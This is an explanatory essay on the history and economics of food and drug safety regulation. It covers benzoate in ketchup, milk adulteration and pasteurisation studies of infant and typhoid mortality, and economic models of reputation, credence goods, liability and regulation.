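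Sulphites are still common in wine and dried fruit, but labels must declare them because they can cause dangerous asthma attacks in sensitive people. A trial of twelve healthy men could easily have included no one with this sensitivity. Saltpetre, the substance Wiley found least harmful, now causes more concern than benzoate. Regulators limit nitrates such as saltpetre, and the related nitrites, in cured meat, partly because they can form compounds that cause cancer.

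### Heinz and ketchup without benzoate

Heinz at first defended benzoate. The pamphlet reprints speeches to food officials by its chemist, Glen Mason, and its vice-president, Sebastian Mueller. Mason had sealed tomato pulp in sterilised bottles, and after about sixty hours the corks blew out one after another. Mueller said that mould was worse for the customer than a small amount of benzoate. Heinz later took benzoate out of its ketchup, and the pamphlet uses these speeches against the company.

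Bitting showed in 1907 that others could do the same. Workers at a clean factory in Indiana cooked sound, ripe tomatoes with sugar, salt, vinegar and spices until the pulp had shrunk by about half, then bottled it hot under sterilised corks. Ten months later, only four or five of the 1,296 bottles had spoiled, because of leaking corks or cracked necks. Mason had failed with plain pulp, which was much harder to keep than a concentrated, acidic ketchup.

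Ketchup without preservative cost more to make. One manufacturer told Wiley that he had to charge 15 to 20 cents extra per case, or less than a cent a bottle if a case held two dozen. A well-known brand such as Heinz could hope to recover the money from customers who were afraid of chemicals. Heinz also stood to gain if the government banned benzoate, since rivals who used cannery waste would have had to buy better tomatoes and clean their factories. It may have been aware of this advantage and also sincerely wanted purer food.

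Customers got cleaner ketchup, but the absence of benzoate itself probably did little to make it safer. They also had to store it more carefully, since Bitting's ketchup, once opened, went mouldy after about six days in a warm kitchen and after 27 days on a cold porch. Defenders of benzoate argued that it mattered most to poor families who had no way to keep food cold. They also pointed out that ketchup without benzoate contained more vinegar, which is a preservative too. One manufacturer's benzoate-free ketchup had nearly twice as much acetic acid as its version with benzoate.

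The labels were not always true. Of the ketchup bottles Bitting bought from grocers, 66 supposedly contained no preservative, but two of these formed crystals of benzoic acid. A buyer could not have detected this at the table, and an honest firm could lose sales to a cheaper one that falsely made the same claim.

Wiley wrote in 1929 that manufacturers had rarely used benzoate even after the government allowed it. He also wrote that one of the companies fighting Indiana's ban had stopped using it after hearing the evidence. "Rarely" is too strong for the early years, since more than a third of the ketchup Bitting bought declared benzoate on the label. If most firms abandoned it later, the decision was only partly voluntary, because from 1909 anyone who used benzoate had to tell customers.

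## Milk and infant deaths: evidence from mortality records

Milk worried reformers more than any other food, because so many city babies lived on it. New Jersey's milk inspector wrote in 1877 that thousands of children starved every year on skimmed and watered milk. If he was right, everyday cheating by dairymen killed far more people than the Bradford sweets, the arsenical beer and Massengill's elixir together. We can use death records to test whether policing milk saved lives, because American cities began doing it at different times. The records suggest that some milk rules prevented many deaths from typhoid and diarrhoea, but it is hard to show that they saved babies.

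### How milk could kill a baby

Dealers cheated on milk mainly by adding water and skimming off the cream. Both made the milk less nutritious, and mothers often thinned cow's milk with water themselves, so some babies drank milk that had been diluted twice. Dealers restored the colour, body and taste with caramel, dyes, salt and sugar, according to *Safeguarding Consumers through Minimum Quality Standards* (Anderson, Charles and colleagues, 2022). The added water could do more harm than the missing nutrients, since it sometimes carried typhoid.

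Some dealers also added formaldehyde. Wiley complained that it kept old milk from tasting sour but left many disease germs alive. Chicago's first inspectors concentrated on skimming, and dealers there kept adding formaldehyde, borax and carbonate of soda for years.

Unadulterated milk could also kill. Some cows had tuberculosis, some milkers unknowingly carried typhoid, and customers dipped their fingers into open vats to taste the milk. Feigenbaum, Hoehn-Velasco and Wahlers (2026) report in *Milk Pasteurization and Mortality* that typhoid made up nearly 80 per cent of the milk-borne outbreaks that American investigators traced between 1906 and 1926.

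Bottle-fed babies died more often than breastfed ones. Works in Progress' *Making American milk safe* cites an early twentieth-century New York study of 1,065 infants who died of diarrhoeal diseases. Of these, 16.7 per cent had been fed only breast milk and 60.6 per cent had had none. If 55 per cent of the city's living babies were fed only breast milk and 25 per cent had none, those who had none were about eight times as likely to die of diarrhoea as those fed nothing else. But bottle-fed babies also faced dirty bottles and dirty water, and missed the protection that breast milk gives against infection, so the gap doesn't show how many deaths dairymen caused.

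### Swill milk and the 8,000 babies

Distillers in New York and Brooklyn kept cows in cramped sheds and fed them swill, the hot mash left over from making whisky. Many of the cows were diseased and covered in ulcers. Dealers added starch and plaster of Paris to make the milk look better and sold it as "pure country milk". On 8 May 1858 the newspaperman Frank Leslie published an exposé that called the distillers "milk murderers" (Smithsonian magazine's *The Surprisingly Intolerant History of Milk* reprints part of it). Doctors then wrote to his paper blaming swill milk for diarrhoea, cholera and marasmus (wasting), according to The Saturday Evening Post's *Swill Milk* (2025).

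Writers often say that swill milk killed 8,000 infants a year. The number seems to come from The New York Times, which Bunk's *The 19th-Century Swill Milk Scandal That Poisoned Infants With Whiskey Runoff* credits for it. But Bunk writes that nearly 8,000 babies a year died of uncontrollable diarrhoea, which is a different claim, because babies who never drank swill milk died of diarrhoea too. Counting the victims of swill milk would have required finding out what each dead baby had drunk and comparing death rates with those of babies on other milk. Death records of the 1850s listed a cause, such as marasmus, but didn't record what the baby had been fed.

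The figure is also implausibly large. New York had about 800,000 people in 1860. At 37 births per thousand people, a reasonable guess for a city with many young immigrants, about 30,000 babies were born there each year. In 1880, 28.8 per cent of New York babies died before their first birthday. At that rate, about 8,500 infants a year would have died of all causes around 1860, so swill milk would have had to cause nearly every infant death in the city. Even with Brooklyn included, it would have had to cause about 70 per cent of infant deaths, which leaves too few for pneumonia, measles and premature birth.

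Swill milk probably killed babies, perhaps hundreds a year, perhaps a few thousand. Wilson, in *NYC once had its own milk scandal*, compares it with the melamine poisoning in China. But melamine caused kidney stones, while swill milk left no distinctive sign that would let doctors count its victims. New York State banned the use of distillery waste as feed in 1862, which might have shown whether infant deaths fell without it. However, the feeding continued, according to *Swill Milk*, an article on a website about antique microscope slides.

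### Comparing cities before and after they changed the rules

One official, a Dr Pooler, credited New York's milk inspectors with 3,673 fewer child deaths in 1883 than in 1882. But death rates in big American cities were already falling, and deaths vary from year to year for many reasons, such as a cool summer.

Economists have tried to get better estimates of a rule's effect by comparing cities that adopted it with cities that had not. Suppose deaths fall by 20 per 100,000 people in cities that start inspecting milk and by 12 in cities that don't. The estimated effect of inspection is then 8 fewer deaths per 100,000. This method works only if death rates in the two groups would have changed by the same amount without inspection, so researchers check whether they followed similar trends before it began.

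Anderson and colleagues used this method to study inspection of milk for watering and skimming. Komisarow (2017) studied dairy farm inspections in *Public health regulation and mortality*. *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2022) covers measures including tuberculosis tests for cows and limits on bacteria. Feigenbaum and colleagues studied city ordinances that required pasteurisation, heating milk enough to kill dangerous germs.

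| Rule | US cities and years | Deaths under age one | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection for watering and skimming (Anderson and colleagues) | 35 cities, 1880–1910 | No clear change | Typhoid and diarrhoea together down 13% after five years, 19% after ten or more |
| Farm inspection (Komisarow) | 40 cities, 1900–1920 | No clear change | Diarrhoea among one-year-olds down 14% |
| Bacteria limits and cattle testing (Anderson and colleagues) | 25 cities, 1900–1940 | No clear change | No clear change |
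| Pasteurisation ordinances (Feigenbaum and colleagues) | Cities with and without ordinances, 1905–1936 | No clear change | Typhoid down 34%; typhoid, scarlet fever and non-pulmonary tuberculosis together down 16% |

### Rules against watering

Inspectors usually required milk to contain at least 12 per cent solids. They tested it with a lactometer, a float that sinks deeper in less dense milk. Dealers could easily cheat the test by skimming off the cream, which makes milk denser, and then adding water until the reading was normal. Cities therefore hired chemists to check suspicious samples.

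Boston shows that determined inspectors could stop most watering of milk. James Babcock took over the city's milk inspection in April 1885, and by June his department was testing 1,070 samples a month, up from fewer than 100. At first he mostly sent warnings, and 39 per cent of samples that summer contained added water. By 1888 the share was 8.5 per cent. Testing more samples can't alone explain the drop, because the share was still high during the first three months of mass testing.

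Five years after inspection began, the 35 cities had 31 fewer deaths from typhoid and diarrhoea per 100,000 people. The estimate is somewhat uncertain. *Minimum quality standards and the health of consumers*, a later summary by Rees, one of the researchers, gives a 12 per cent fall after five years instead of 13. A statistical method that allows the effect to differ between cities gives a fall of 17 per cent after five years and 38 per cent after ten or more.

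Typhoid deaths fell fastest, by 37 per cent within two years. But they had been rising before inspection began, probably because outbreaks persuaded cities to hire inspectors. Anderson and colleagues take the sudden reversal as convincing evidence that inspection worked, though some of it may just be outbreaks dying down on their own.

The researchers also considered whether publicity about bad milk had led parents to boil it. They checked deaths from diphtheria, which raw milk can carry but water can't, and found no decline. This is a weak test because diphtheria spread mostly through coughs and sneezes, so its death rate might hardly have changed even if every family had boiled its milk.

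Most people who died of diarrhoea were infants, yet inspection reduced deaths from diarrhoea without clearly reducing infant deaths. The effect on infant mortality may have been too small to detect. Infants accounted for 53 per cent of deaths from typhoid and diarrhoea in 1900. If they got the same share of the benefit, 31 fewer deaths per 100,000 people would include about 16 infants. The 35 cities had 564 infant deaths per 100,000 people in 1880, so infant mortality would have fallen by only about 3 per cent, or by 4 or 5 per cent after ten years. A change that small would be hard to distinguish from the effects of heatwaves and epidemics. *Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts* (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2019), an earlier draft of the 25-city study, put the fall in infant mortality after water filtration at 11 to 12 per cent.

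The result still counts against the New Jersey inspector's claim. If watered milk had been starving babies on the scale he described, infant deaths should have fallen by much more than 3 per cent wherever inspectors controlled watering. Perhaps other cities never controlled it as Boston did. But the deaths that inspection seems to have prevented were from infections, which suggests that watering killed people mainly through germs in the water, and that a rule against fraud probably saved lives by keeping dirty water out of milk.

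### Rules against germs

Results for farm inspection have been less consistent. Komisarow found that it prevented 1.3 deaths from diarrhoea a year per thousand one-year-olds, and that the benefits were at least twice the costs. An earlier conference paper of Komisarow's, *The Effects of Clean-Milk Regulations on Urban Infant Mortality, 1900-1910*, reported almost the opposite, with infant deaths falling by 14 to 21 per cent and no change in deaths at ages one to four. The earlier paper covered fewer years and also counted rules on laboratory testing, but the shift in the effect from one age group to another is still a reason for some doubt. Newspapers and health reports often contradict the standard list of dates on which cities began inspecting farms, which may explain part of the inconsistency.

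Limits on bacteria in milk had no measured benefit, though the limits may have been too lax. Boston set the first in 1905, at 500,000 bacteria per cubic centimetre. Testing cattle for tuberculosis had no visible effect on city death rates either. Chicago ordered tests in 1908, but full enforcement could have meant slaughtering up to a quarter of the cattle in Illinois, and the state banned the city's testing rule. Bovine tuberculosis declined only after a federal eradication campaign began in 1917. The city results are therefore poor evidence about what thorough testing could do.

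The evidence for pasteurisation is better. Feigenbaum and colleagues compared cities that passed pasteurisation ordinances with larger cities that had none by 1936, or that still pasteurised 80 per cent of their milk or less around 1930. The two groups had followed similar trends before the ordinances. Typhoid fell after the ordinances even when the researchers left out cities that had begun filtering or chlorinating their water within seven years of passing one. Deaths from scarlet fever and non-pulmonary tuberculosis, which don't spread through water, also fell, by about 25 per cent.

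The 34 per cent fall in typhoid deaths may be too large to credit entirely to pasteurisation. An ordinance raised the pasteurised share of a city's milk by only 15 to 18 percentage points, because dealers were already pasteurising much of it. If the share rose from 70 to 87 per cent, the amount of raw milk fell by a little over half. For that to cut typhoid deaths by a third, raw milk would have had to cause about 60 per cent of them, which seems high for a disease that also spread through water and personal contact. Ordinances may also have helped by setting temperatures and times for dealers who had been heating milk carelessly.

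Studies of wider areas have found less benefit. Saavedra (2025), in *Legislating Longevity*, examined state health laws from 1911 to 1928 and found no fall in overall mortality after dairy laws. Mortality was slightly higher after one group of these laws, probably because legislators were responding to outbreaks. Rippley (2026), in *Early Dairy Regulation*, used census records for about 55 million children and found that raw milk laws produced no average reduction in child deaths. These results don't really contradict the city studies, because typhoid caused a small share of all deaths and small towns often enforced the rules badly.

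Of these rules, pasteurisation has the strongest support from the mortality evidence, and herd testing has almost none. Inspection against watering, though aimed at fraud, has a larger estimated effect per person than pasteurisation, but the evidence that it caused the fall in deaths is weaker. Pasteurisation ordinances prevented an estimated 800 to 1,200 deaths a year, or about four per 100,000 people if the cities that passed them had 25 million inhabitants. The estimate for inspection is 31 per 100,000 after five years, partly because cities in the 1880s and 1890s had much more typhoid and diarrhoea to prevent.

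### Why pasteurisation laws did not clearly save babies

Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest that many babies were drinking safer milk before the law required it. Doctors had been telling mothers to heat milk since the 1880s, and charities gave pasteurised milk to poor families. Dealers also had reasons to pasteurise, since the milk kept longer and the process cost less than half a cent a gallon in 1922. More than 80 per cent of Boston's milk was pasteurised in 1915, before the city had an ordinance.

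Infant deaths fell as the pasteurised share of a city's milk rose, whether or not a law required pasteurisation. By 1936, 135 cities pasteurised their entire milk supply, 70 of them without a legal requirement. The correlation doesn't prove cause and effect, because a city where dealers pasteurised early may also have had richer or better-informed parents, but it is still some of the better evidence that voluntary conduct made a food safer.

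Voluntary pasteurisation had limits. In 1936 dealers pasteurised over 97 per cent of the milk in cities of more than half a million people, but only about a quarter in towns of one or two thousand. Typhoid deaths fell more clearly after an ordinance than after a voluntary rise in the pasteurised share. A mother could protect her baby by buying pasteurised milk, but this didn't protect a neighbour who bought raw milk from a dairy with a typhoid carrier.

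### Certified milk

Some doctors thought the answer was cleaner raw milk. Henry Coit, a doctor in Newark, New Jersey, lost a young son to milk-borne diphtheria in 1887. According to Coit's account, quoted by Sanitarc, an online history of sanitation, the state's dairy commissioner told him when he pressed for reform that it might not come in their generation. In April 1893, he and other local doctors set up the Essex County Medical Milk Commission, which signed contracts with dairymen on how to produce their milk.

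The doctors were volunteers who visited the dairies and certified the milk only if the expert reports were satisfactory. A bacteriologist had to find no disease-causing bacteria and few of any other kind. *Medical Milk Commissions and Certified Milk* explains that a dairyman named Francisco registered the word "certified" at the Patent Office in 1904 to stop producers without a contract from using it, though other medical commissions could use it freely. Certified milk was a voluntary scheme with outside inspectors, a written standard and a protected label.

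The main problem with certified milk was its price. Coit had wanted the poorest baby in Newark to fare as well as Thomas Edison's, but certified milk cost nearly twice as much as other milk. The gap later narrowed, and in large cities in 1936 certified raw milk averaged 17.4 cents, compared with 13.3 cents for high-grade pasteurised milk. By then less than 3 per cent of the milk in those cities was unpasteurised, so certified raw milk's share can't have been larger than that. It was probably never much larger, since few families could afford it.

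In 1893 Nathan Straus, a co-owner of Macy's department store, began opening depots that sold pasteurised milk to poor families at a loss or gave it away. By 1920 he had set up 297 of them in 36 cities. This effort was also voluntary, but it depended on Straus being rich and willing to lose money.

Certification also could not guarantee safe milk. A clean dairy could still have an infected cow or milker, and tuberculosis was found in one of Coit's certified dairies. Pasteurisation would have killed the germs, but Coit dismissed it as a way of making "dirty milk clean". In 1915, seven years after the US Public Health Service recommended pasteurisation for the whole country, he still called it a "temporary expedient".

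## Economic theory: when firms make safe products without being forced

Many American dairies pasteurised their milk before any law required it, yet every London loaf that Hassall tested contained alum. Economists explain such differences mainly by how much a seller would lose by cheating and how likely customers are to find out. On this view, firms will often maintain the quality that customers can judge, but they have much less reason to prevent harm that is slow or hard to trace.

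### Repeat custom and brands

A firm that wants repeat customers has a reason not to cheat them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this reason is strong enough to prevent cheating. In their model, no court enforces promises, and managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Buyers cannot recognise high quality before they buy. But if a firm cheats one customer, all customers know by the next period and stop buying from it.

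Even so, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. An honest firm then earns nothing above its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. A cheat makes one period's profit. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for high quality. To keep firms honest, the price has to be high enough that their future profits are worth more than one round of cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the extra that buyers pay to "protection money". They think a high enough price usually exists. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, it exists unless a cheat could expand its output by more than about 20 times its honest sales.

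High profits attract new firms, but they can't win customers by charging less, because customers take a low price as a sign of cheating. Instead, they compete by spending on things that would be worthless without the firm's good name, such as an expensive sign or an advertising campaign. The money works like a deposit that the firm loses if it cheats, so even an advertisement that contains no information may reassure buyers. In the late 1970s, unbranded products had 7 per cent of the American market for ordinary aspirin but only 1 per cent of the market for children's aspirin. Klein and Leffler attribute this to parents paying more for assurance when a bad product would do more harm.

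Patent medicines are a difficult case for this theory because their makers advertised heavily and had valuable brands to protect. But a brand gives its owner a reason to prevent harm only if customers will blame the product for it, and parents could seldom trace a baby's death to a morphine syrup.

Repeat custom also fails to keep a firm honest if everybody knows when the firm will close. In its last period it has no later sales to lose, so it cheats, and customers who expect this won't pay for quality. The firm therefore has no future profit to protect in the period before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain closing date avoids this problem, but a firm close to bankruptcy still has little to lose.

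### Certifiers, shops and insurers

Customers don't have to detect danger themselves if somebody else does it for them. *The Sensible Alternative*, an essay by critics of the FDA who want drug approval to be voluntary, describes several kinds of organizations that could do this. Underwriters' Laboratories tests electrical goods and lets manufacturers put its mark on those that pass. Consumer Reports sells its findings to consumers. Pharmacies, hospitals and health plans have a reason to refuse dangerous drugs because they want to keep their own customers, and health plans also have to pay their members' medical bills.

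The essay argues that most people would think it crazy for a federal agency to have to approve every electrical product before sale, so they should not accept the same system for drugs. But a laboratory can find out fairly quickly whether a toaster gives people shocks. A drug may harm one patient in several thousand, or only after years of use, and the harm may look like an ordinary illness. A private certifier could run the large trials needed to detect such harm, and many doctors would no doubt insist on its approval. The scheme would still miss firms that, like Massengill, didn't apply.

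Insurers can also make firms more careful. If an insurer can see what precautions a firm takes, it can charge careless firms more, which gives them a reason to improve before they injure anyone. However, *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) points out that insurance makes firms less careful if the insurer cannot see their precautions, because the insurer pays for their mistakes.

### Useful products that arrive late

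Rules that keep out dangerous drugs also delay useful ones, and some people die waiting for them. Milton and Rose Friedman argued in *Free to Choose* (1980) that officials' incentives tend to make even a well-meaning agency too cautious. An official who approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous will be blamed in the newspapers, but one who holds back a drug that would have saved many lives will probably hear no complaint, because the patients who die without it won't know it could have saved them.

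There is some evidence that approval rules have this drawback. Law summarises a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that the 1962 law requiring proof that drugs worked had greatly reduced the number of new drugs and done more harm than good. Peter Temin replied in 1980 that much of the decline had happened before 1962. A 1981 study by Steven Wiggins again found that FDA approval had reduced the supply of new medicines. It seems fairly clear that approval rules reduce the supply, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

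*The Sensible Alternative* goes further and treats the years before 1962 as proof that free markets and lawsuits kept unsafe drugs to a minimum. It calls the 107 deaths it attributes to Elixir Sulfanilamide the worst disaster of that period, and a "drop in the bucket" beside the deaths it blames on the FDA since 1962. This is a weak argument about safety rules for two reasons. First, the United States had premarket approval after 1938, so the later part of this record doesn't show what markets and lawsuits achieve on their own. The essay notes that the thalidomide disaster happened in Europe, but an FDA reviewer had used the 1938 law to keep the drug off the American market. Second, the elixir was only the most visible disaster. If Kebler's survey is anywhere near right, headache powders killed far more people.

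### How much a recall costs the firm

*The Sensible Alternative* also says that a drug company suffers "devastating losses" when it harms its customers, but gives no figures. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman tried to measure such losses in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). They looked at how the share prices of American drug and car companies moved when they recalled products. Shareholders lost far more than it cost to destroy or repair the faulty goods, which suggests that investors expected the firms to lose customers or lawsuits as well. Rival companies' shares also fell.

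George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly reexamined the car recalls in 1988. After correcting what they regarded as errors in the data, they found little evidence that recalls had affected share prices. Their criticism did not cover the drug recalls, so the evidence for a large penalty is stronger for drugs than for cars.

Even the higher estimates cover only what happens after someone finds the fault. A firm deciding whether to skimp on safety also has to consider the chance that nobody will ever find it. The investors in Bostock's sugar business eventually lost everything, but arsenic from malt had been getting into English beer for years without any maltster losing a customer.

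### Lemons and credence goods

The best-known argument against relying on the market is that sellers may know more than buyers about what they are selling. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) illustrates this with second-hand cars, some of which are bad, or "lemons". Suppose cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2, each car is worth its quality number to its owner, and buyers would pay up to 1.5 times that. If everyone could see the quality, every car could sell at a price that suited both sides.

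Now suppose that only the owners know the quality of their cars. At a price of 1, they offer only cars of quality 0 to 1. The average quality is 0.5, so a buyer values an average car at 0.75 and will not pay 1 for it. If the price falls to 0.75, owners withdraw the cars of quality above 0.75. The average drops to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every price, and nobody trades.

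Akerlof concluded that dishonest dealers can drive out honest ones, and that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade that never takes place. Mustard in Hassall's London fits this well. But most markets don't collapse, because people find ways round the problem, such as the guarantees, brand names, chains and licences that Akerlof lists. He also mentions that Indian housewives picked out stones that traders had deliberately added to their rice, matched to the grains in colour and shape. Buyers can't remove arsenic from food this way.

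Economists therefore sort products by when buyers can judge them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of a search good, which buyers can inspect in the shop. Wine is an experience good, whose quality buyers learn by drinking it. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) introduced the term credence good for something buyers cannot judge even after using it.

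One product can be both an experience good and a credence good. Law points out that flavour is an experience good, while the ingredients of a food and the healing power of a medicine are closer to credence goods. For a Manchester drinker in 1900, the taste of beer was an experience good, which gave brewers a strong reason to get it right, but its safety was a credence good.

Sellers of credence goods don't always have a reason to cheat. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* (1997) shows that customers can sometimes tell from prices and market shares whether a seller would gain by cheating. For example, a mechanic who charges the same whatever he finds has no reason to invent faults. But the model is about experts who tell customers what they need, and beer drinkers couldn't have learned from the price of beer that a sugar maker had changed its grade of acid.

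Careful firms also face rivals who undercut them. Shavell considers customers who know the average risk of a type of product, and buy accordingly, but cannot tell one firm's product from another's. In his model, a firm can't charge more for a safer product, so without liability no firm spends anything on safety. Makers of ketchup without benzoate avoided this problem partly because they could advertise the difference.

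### A worked example

A small model combines these arguments. Suppose an honest firm makes a profit of *h* a year and discounts future money at a rate *r*, so that all its later profits are worth *h*/*r* today. Cheating brings a one-time gain of *g*. With probability *p* customers find out, and the firm loses all its later custom. Honesty pays if

*g* ≤ *p* × *h*/*r*

Klein and Leffler in effect assume that *p*, the chance of discovery, is 1. If *h* is 1, *r* is 0.1 and *g* is 3, the later profits are worth 10, and honesty pays if *p* is at least 0.3. The threshold is the same for a firm that plans to cheat every year until customers catch it.

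A brewer whose beer tastes bad will almost certainly lose customers, so honesty about taste is clearly more profitable than cheating. For a slow poison, *p* might be only 0.05. The expected loss from cheating is then 0.5 and the gain is 3, so a firm that cares only about money will cheat. For repeat business alone to keep the firm honest, its yearly profit would have to be 6 instead of 1. That would require much higher prices, which would also make cheating more profitable.

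Impatient firms also have more reason to cheat. A firm in trouble might discount the future at 50 per cent a year. Its later profits are then worth only 2, so it will cheat even if customers are certain to find out.

Liability adds a second penalty. Suppose the chance that a court makes the firm pay for the slow poison is also 0.05, and that damages are 100. The results are:

| Case | Expected loss of custom | Expected damages | Total, against a gain of 3 | Does honesty pay? |
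|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad taste, *p* = 0.9, no liability | 9 | 0 | 9 | Yes |
| Slow poison, no liability | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Slow poison, firm can pay 100 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Slow poison, firm owns only 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | No |

The last firm cheats because a court cannot take more than the firm owns, so raising the damages to 1,000 would not stop it. In this example, a firm needs assets of at least 50 for liability to deter it from cheating.

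Delay weakens both penalties. If the poison is discovered only after 20 years, damages of 100 are worth about 15 today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The total expected penalty for the richer firm falls from 5.5 to about 0.8, so it cheats too.

These invented numbers illustrate why a certifier or a public laboratory can matter so much. Hassall could not fine anyone, but he raised the chance that customers would hear about a cheat. If regular testing raised *p* for the slow poison from 0.05 to 0.3, repeat custom would be enough to make the firm choose safety, even without damages.

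### People who never bought the product

Repeat custom protects only customers. Someone who catches typhoid from a neighbour who drank infected milk cannot punish the dairy by buying elsewhere. Shavell distinguishes harm to customers from harm to strangers. If customers know exactly how dangerous each firm's product is, they will pay less for a riskier one, and firms take the right amount of care even without liability. If the victims are strangers, the price does not reflect their injuries, however well informed the customers are, so the firm has a financial reason to protect them only if the law makes it pay for the harm.

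In theory, strict liability, under which a firm pays for all the harm it causes, solves this problem. It gives the firm a reason to be careful and raises the price of a dangerous product, so people buy less of it. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took too little care. A firm that takes enough care may still sell too much, because the price doesn't include the cost of the harm its product still causes.

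### When rules work better than lawsuits

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, set out four conditions that decide whether a government should regulate risks in advance or leave them to the courts:

- Who knows more about the risk. If firms know much more than officials, liability is better, because it leaves the decision to them.
- Whether the firm could pay for the harm. If it could not, regulation is better.
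- Whether victims would sue. Regulation is better if they probably would not, for instance because they can't tell who injured them.
- Administrative costs. Liability usually has the advantage, because courts have work to do only after an accident, while inspectors have to check everybody.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) models the first three of these mathematically. Firms can spend money on care to make an accident less likely. An accident would do between $10,000 and $100,000 of damage, depending on the firm, and only the firm knows how much. The regulator knows the range but must set one standard for all firms. Without liability, its best standard makes each firm spend $86.12 on care, which is too much for the least dangerous firms and too little for the most dangerous.

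Under liability the dangerous firms spend more than the safe ones, as they should, but they all spend too little if they might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay in full. Shavell worked out three cases:

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

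In the first two cases it is best to use both a rule and liability. The rule can be fairly lenient, because it only has to catch the firms that liability would leave too careless. The fear of lawsuits makes the other firms do more than the rule requires. In the third case liability is so weak that it adds nothing to the rule.

Food and medicines often meet Shavell's conditions for regulation. His examples include pasteurising milk, where officials can learn the right method fairly easily, and drugs with harmful side effects, where the damage could exceed a firm's assets. Victims also often can't trace the harm to its source. A person with lung cancer may not know whether it came from work, X-rays or neither. But these conditions don't apply equally to every fraud. Chicory in coffee, for example, does little harm, and an ordinary grocer can afford to refund the customer.

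Governments can also try to make liability work better before they replace it, by requiring firms to carry insurance or own a minimum amount of assets before they start operating. Shavell (2005) cites such requirements for drivers, builders, banks and firms that handle hazardous waste. Firms with few assets rarely buy enough insurance voluntarily. Someone who owns $10,000 and insures against a $100,000 claim pays to cover $90,000 of losses that the victim would otherwise bear. But a minimum-asset rule can shut out a small firm whose product would do more good than harm.

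Lawsuits can discourage useful products too. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that courts make mistakes, so even a careful firm can't be sure of winning. If meeting a safety standard reduces or removes a firm's liability, more firms may enter the market. Opponents of regulation are right that rules can delay products, but relying on the courts instead could also keep some products from being sold.

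### Firms that do not know

The worked example is about a firm that knows it is cheating. A firm such as Massengill, which apparently suspected no danger, may not look for one. Suppose a safety test costs 1 and always detects a poison, and a poisoning would cost the firm 200 in damages and lost sales. A firm that puts the chance of poison at one in 1,000 expects the test to save it only 0.2, so it doesn't test. If the true chance is one in 20, the test would save it 10 on average, so skipping the test loses the firm money and can kill its customers.

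Shavell's model includes a version of this problem, in which the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not. If firms greatly underestimate the risk, regulation is better than liability even when they could pay damages and victims would sue. If firms overestimate it, they may take more care than necessary even without a rule.

Officials need to know less to require testing than they do in this model. In 1937, the FDA would have needed to know only that untested medicines are sometimes poisonous, not that diethylene glycol was.

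### Arguments for and against self-regulation

Firms in an industry often have good reasons to regulate themselves. They know their own factories better than officials do and can change a rule without waiting for a legislature. They also suffer for one another's mistakes, as the makers of antitoxin did after the deaths in St. Louis.

Suppose a scandal would cost an industry of 20 equal firms a total of 20, shared evenly. A firm that gains 3 by cheating bears only 1 of that cost, even if the scandal is certain, so it cheats. The other 19 firms lose 19 between them, so they would benefit from paying for an association that inspects members and expels cheats.

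Whether this works depends on how much business a firm would lose if it were expelled. With the earlier numbers, an inspector who catches three cheats in ten is good enough if an expelled firm loses all its later business. If it loses only a fifth, its loss is 2, so it will cheat for a gain of 3 even if the inspector catches every cheat. The firms that most need watching may also never join. And an association that depends on its members' fees will be reluctant to expel a large member, or to publish a finding that frightens every member's customers.

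An association strong enough to put a cheat out of business could do the same to an honest competitor. Akerlof warned that private bodies that vouch for quality can gain harmful concentrations of power. A safety standard that suits the largest members' factories may keep out a cheaper product that is just as safe. Firms can also seek standards from a government that favor them in this way.

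## Who wanted the 1906 law and what it achieved

Many of the companies that the 1906 Food and Drugs Act regulated had wanted some version of it, so some historians suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry controls a rule and profits from it at the public's expense. Others blame officials who wanted more power. Economists call both rent-seeking, which means using government to gain income without producing more. The evidence suggests that established producers, officials and reformers all pushed for the law, and that the producers who expected to profit most gained less than they hoped. Food probably improved, but patent medicines largely escaped regulation.

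### Butter, meat and whiskey

A French chemist invented margarine in 1869, and working-class American families soon began buying it because it cost much less than butter. Dairy farmers responded by lobbying for state laws that required manufacturers to colour it differently from butter, or banned it from boarding houses, prisons and restaurants. Law and Libecap report that in 1886 Congress taxed margarine at 2 cents a pound and set annual licence fees of $600 for makers, $480 for wholesalers and $48 for shopkeepers. For a shop that sold ten pounds a week, the licence alone came to 9 cents a pound. Congress also required stamps on margarine, which made it harder for grocers to pass it off as butter. But the taxes did little to help customers who knew it was margarine and wanted it because it was cheap.

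The fight over meat was less one-sided. Refrigerated rail cars let large packers slaughter cattle in Chicago and ship the carcasses east. This undercut local butchers, who said the meat was unsafe. The economist Gary Libecap argued in 1992 that these butchers and western cattle raisers together won the federal Meat Inspection Act of 1891. The cattlemen wanted inspection to answer claims that their animals were diseased. The packers also supported it because it helped them sell abroad.

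Libecap thought the big packers had too much money tied up in their plants to risk selling diseased meat. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found in 2015 that the packers often sold it anyway. Law cites Olmstead and Rhode's estimate that the government's campaign against Texas fever was worth 9 to 20 times its cost. However, Texas fever is a disease of cattle, so the estimate mainly shows that the campaign was good for farmers. Bovine tuberculosis matters more for food safety.

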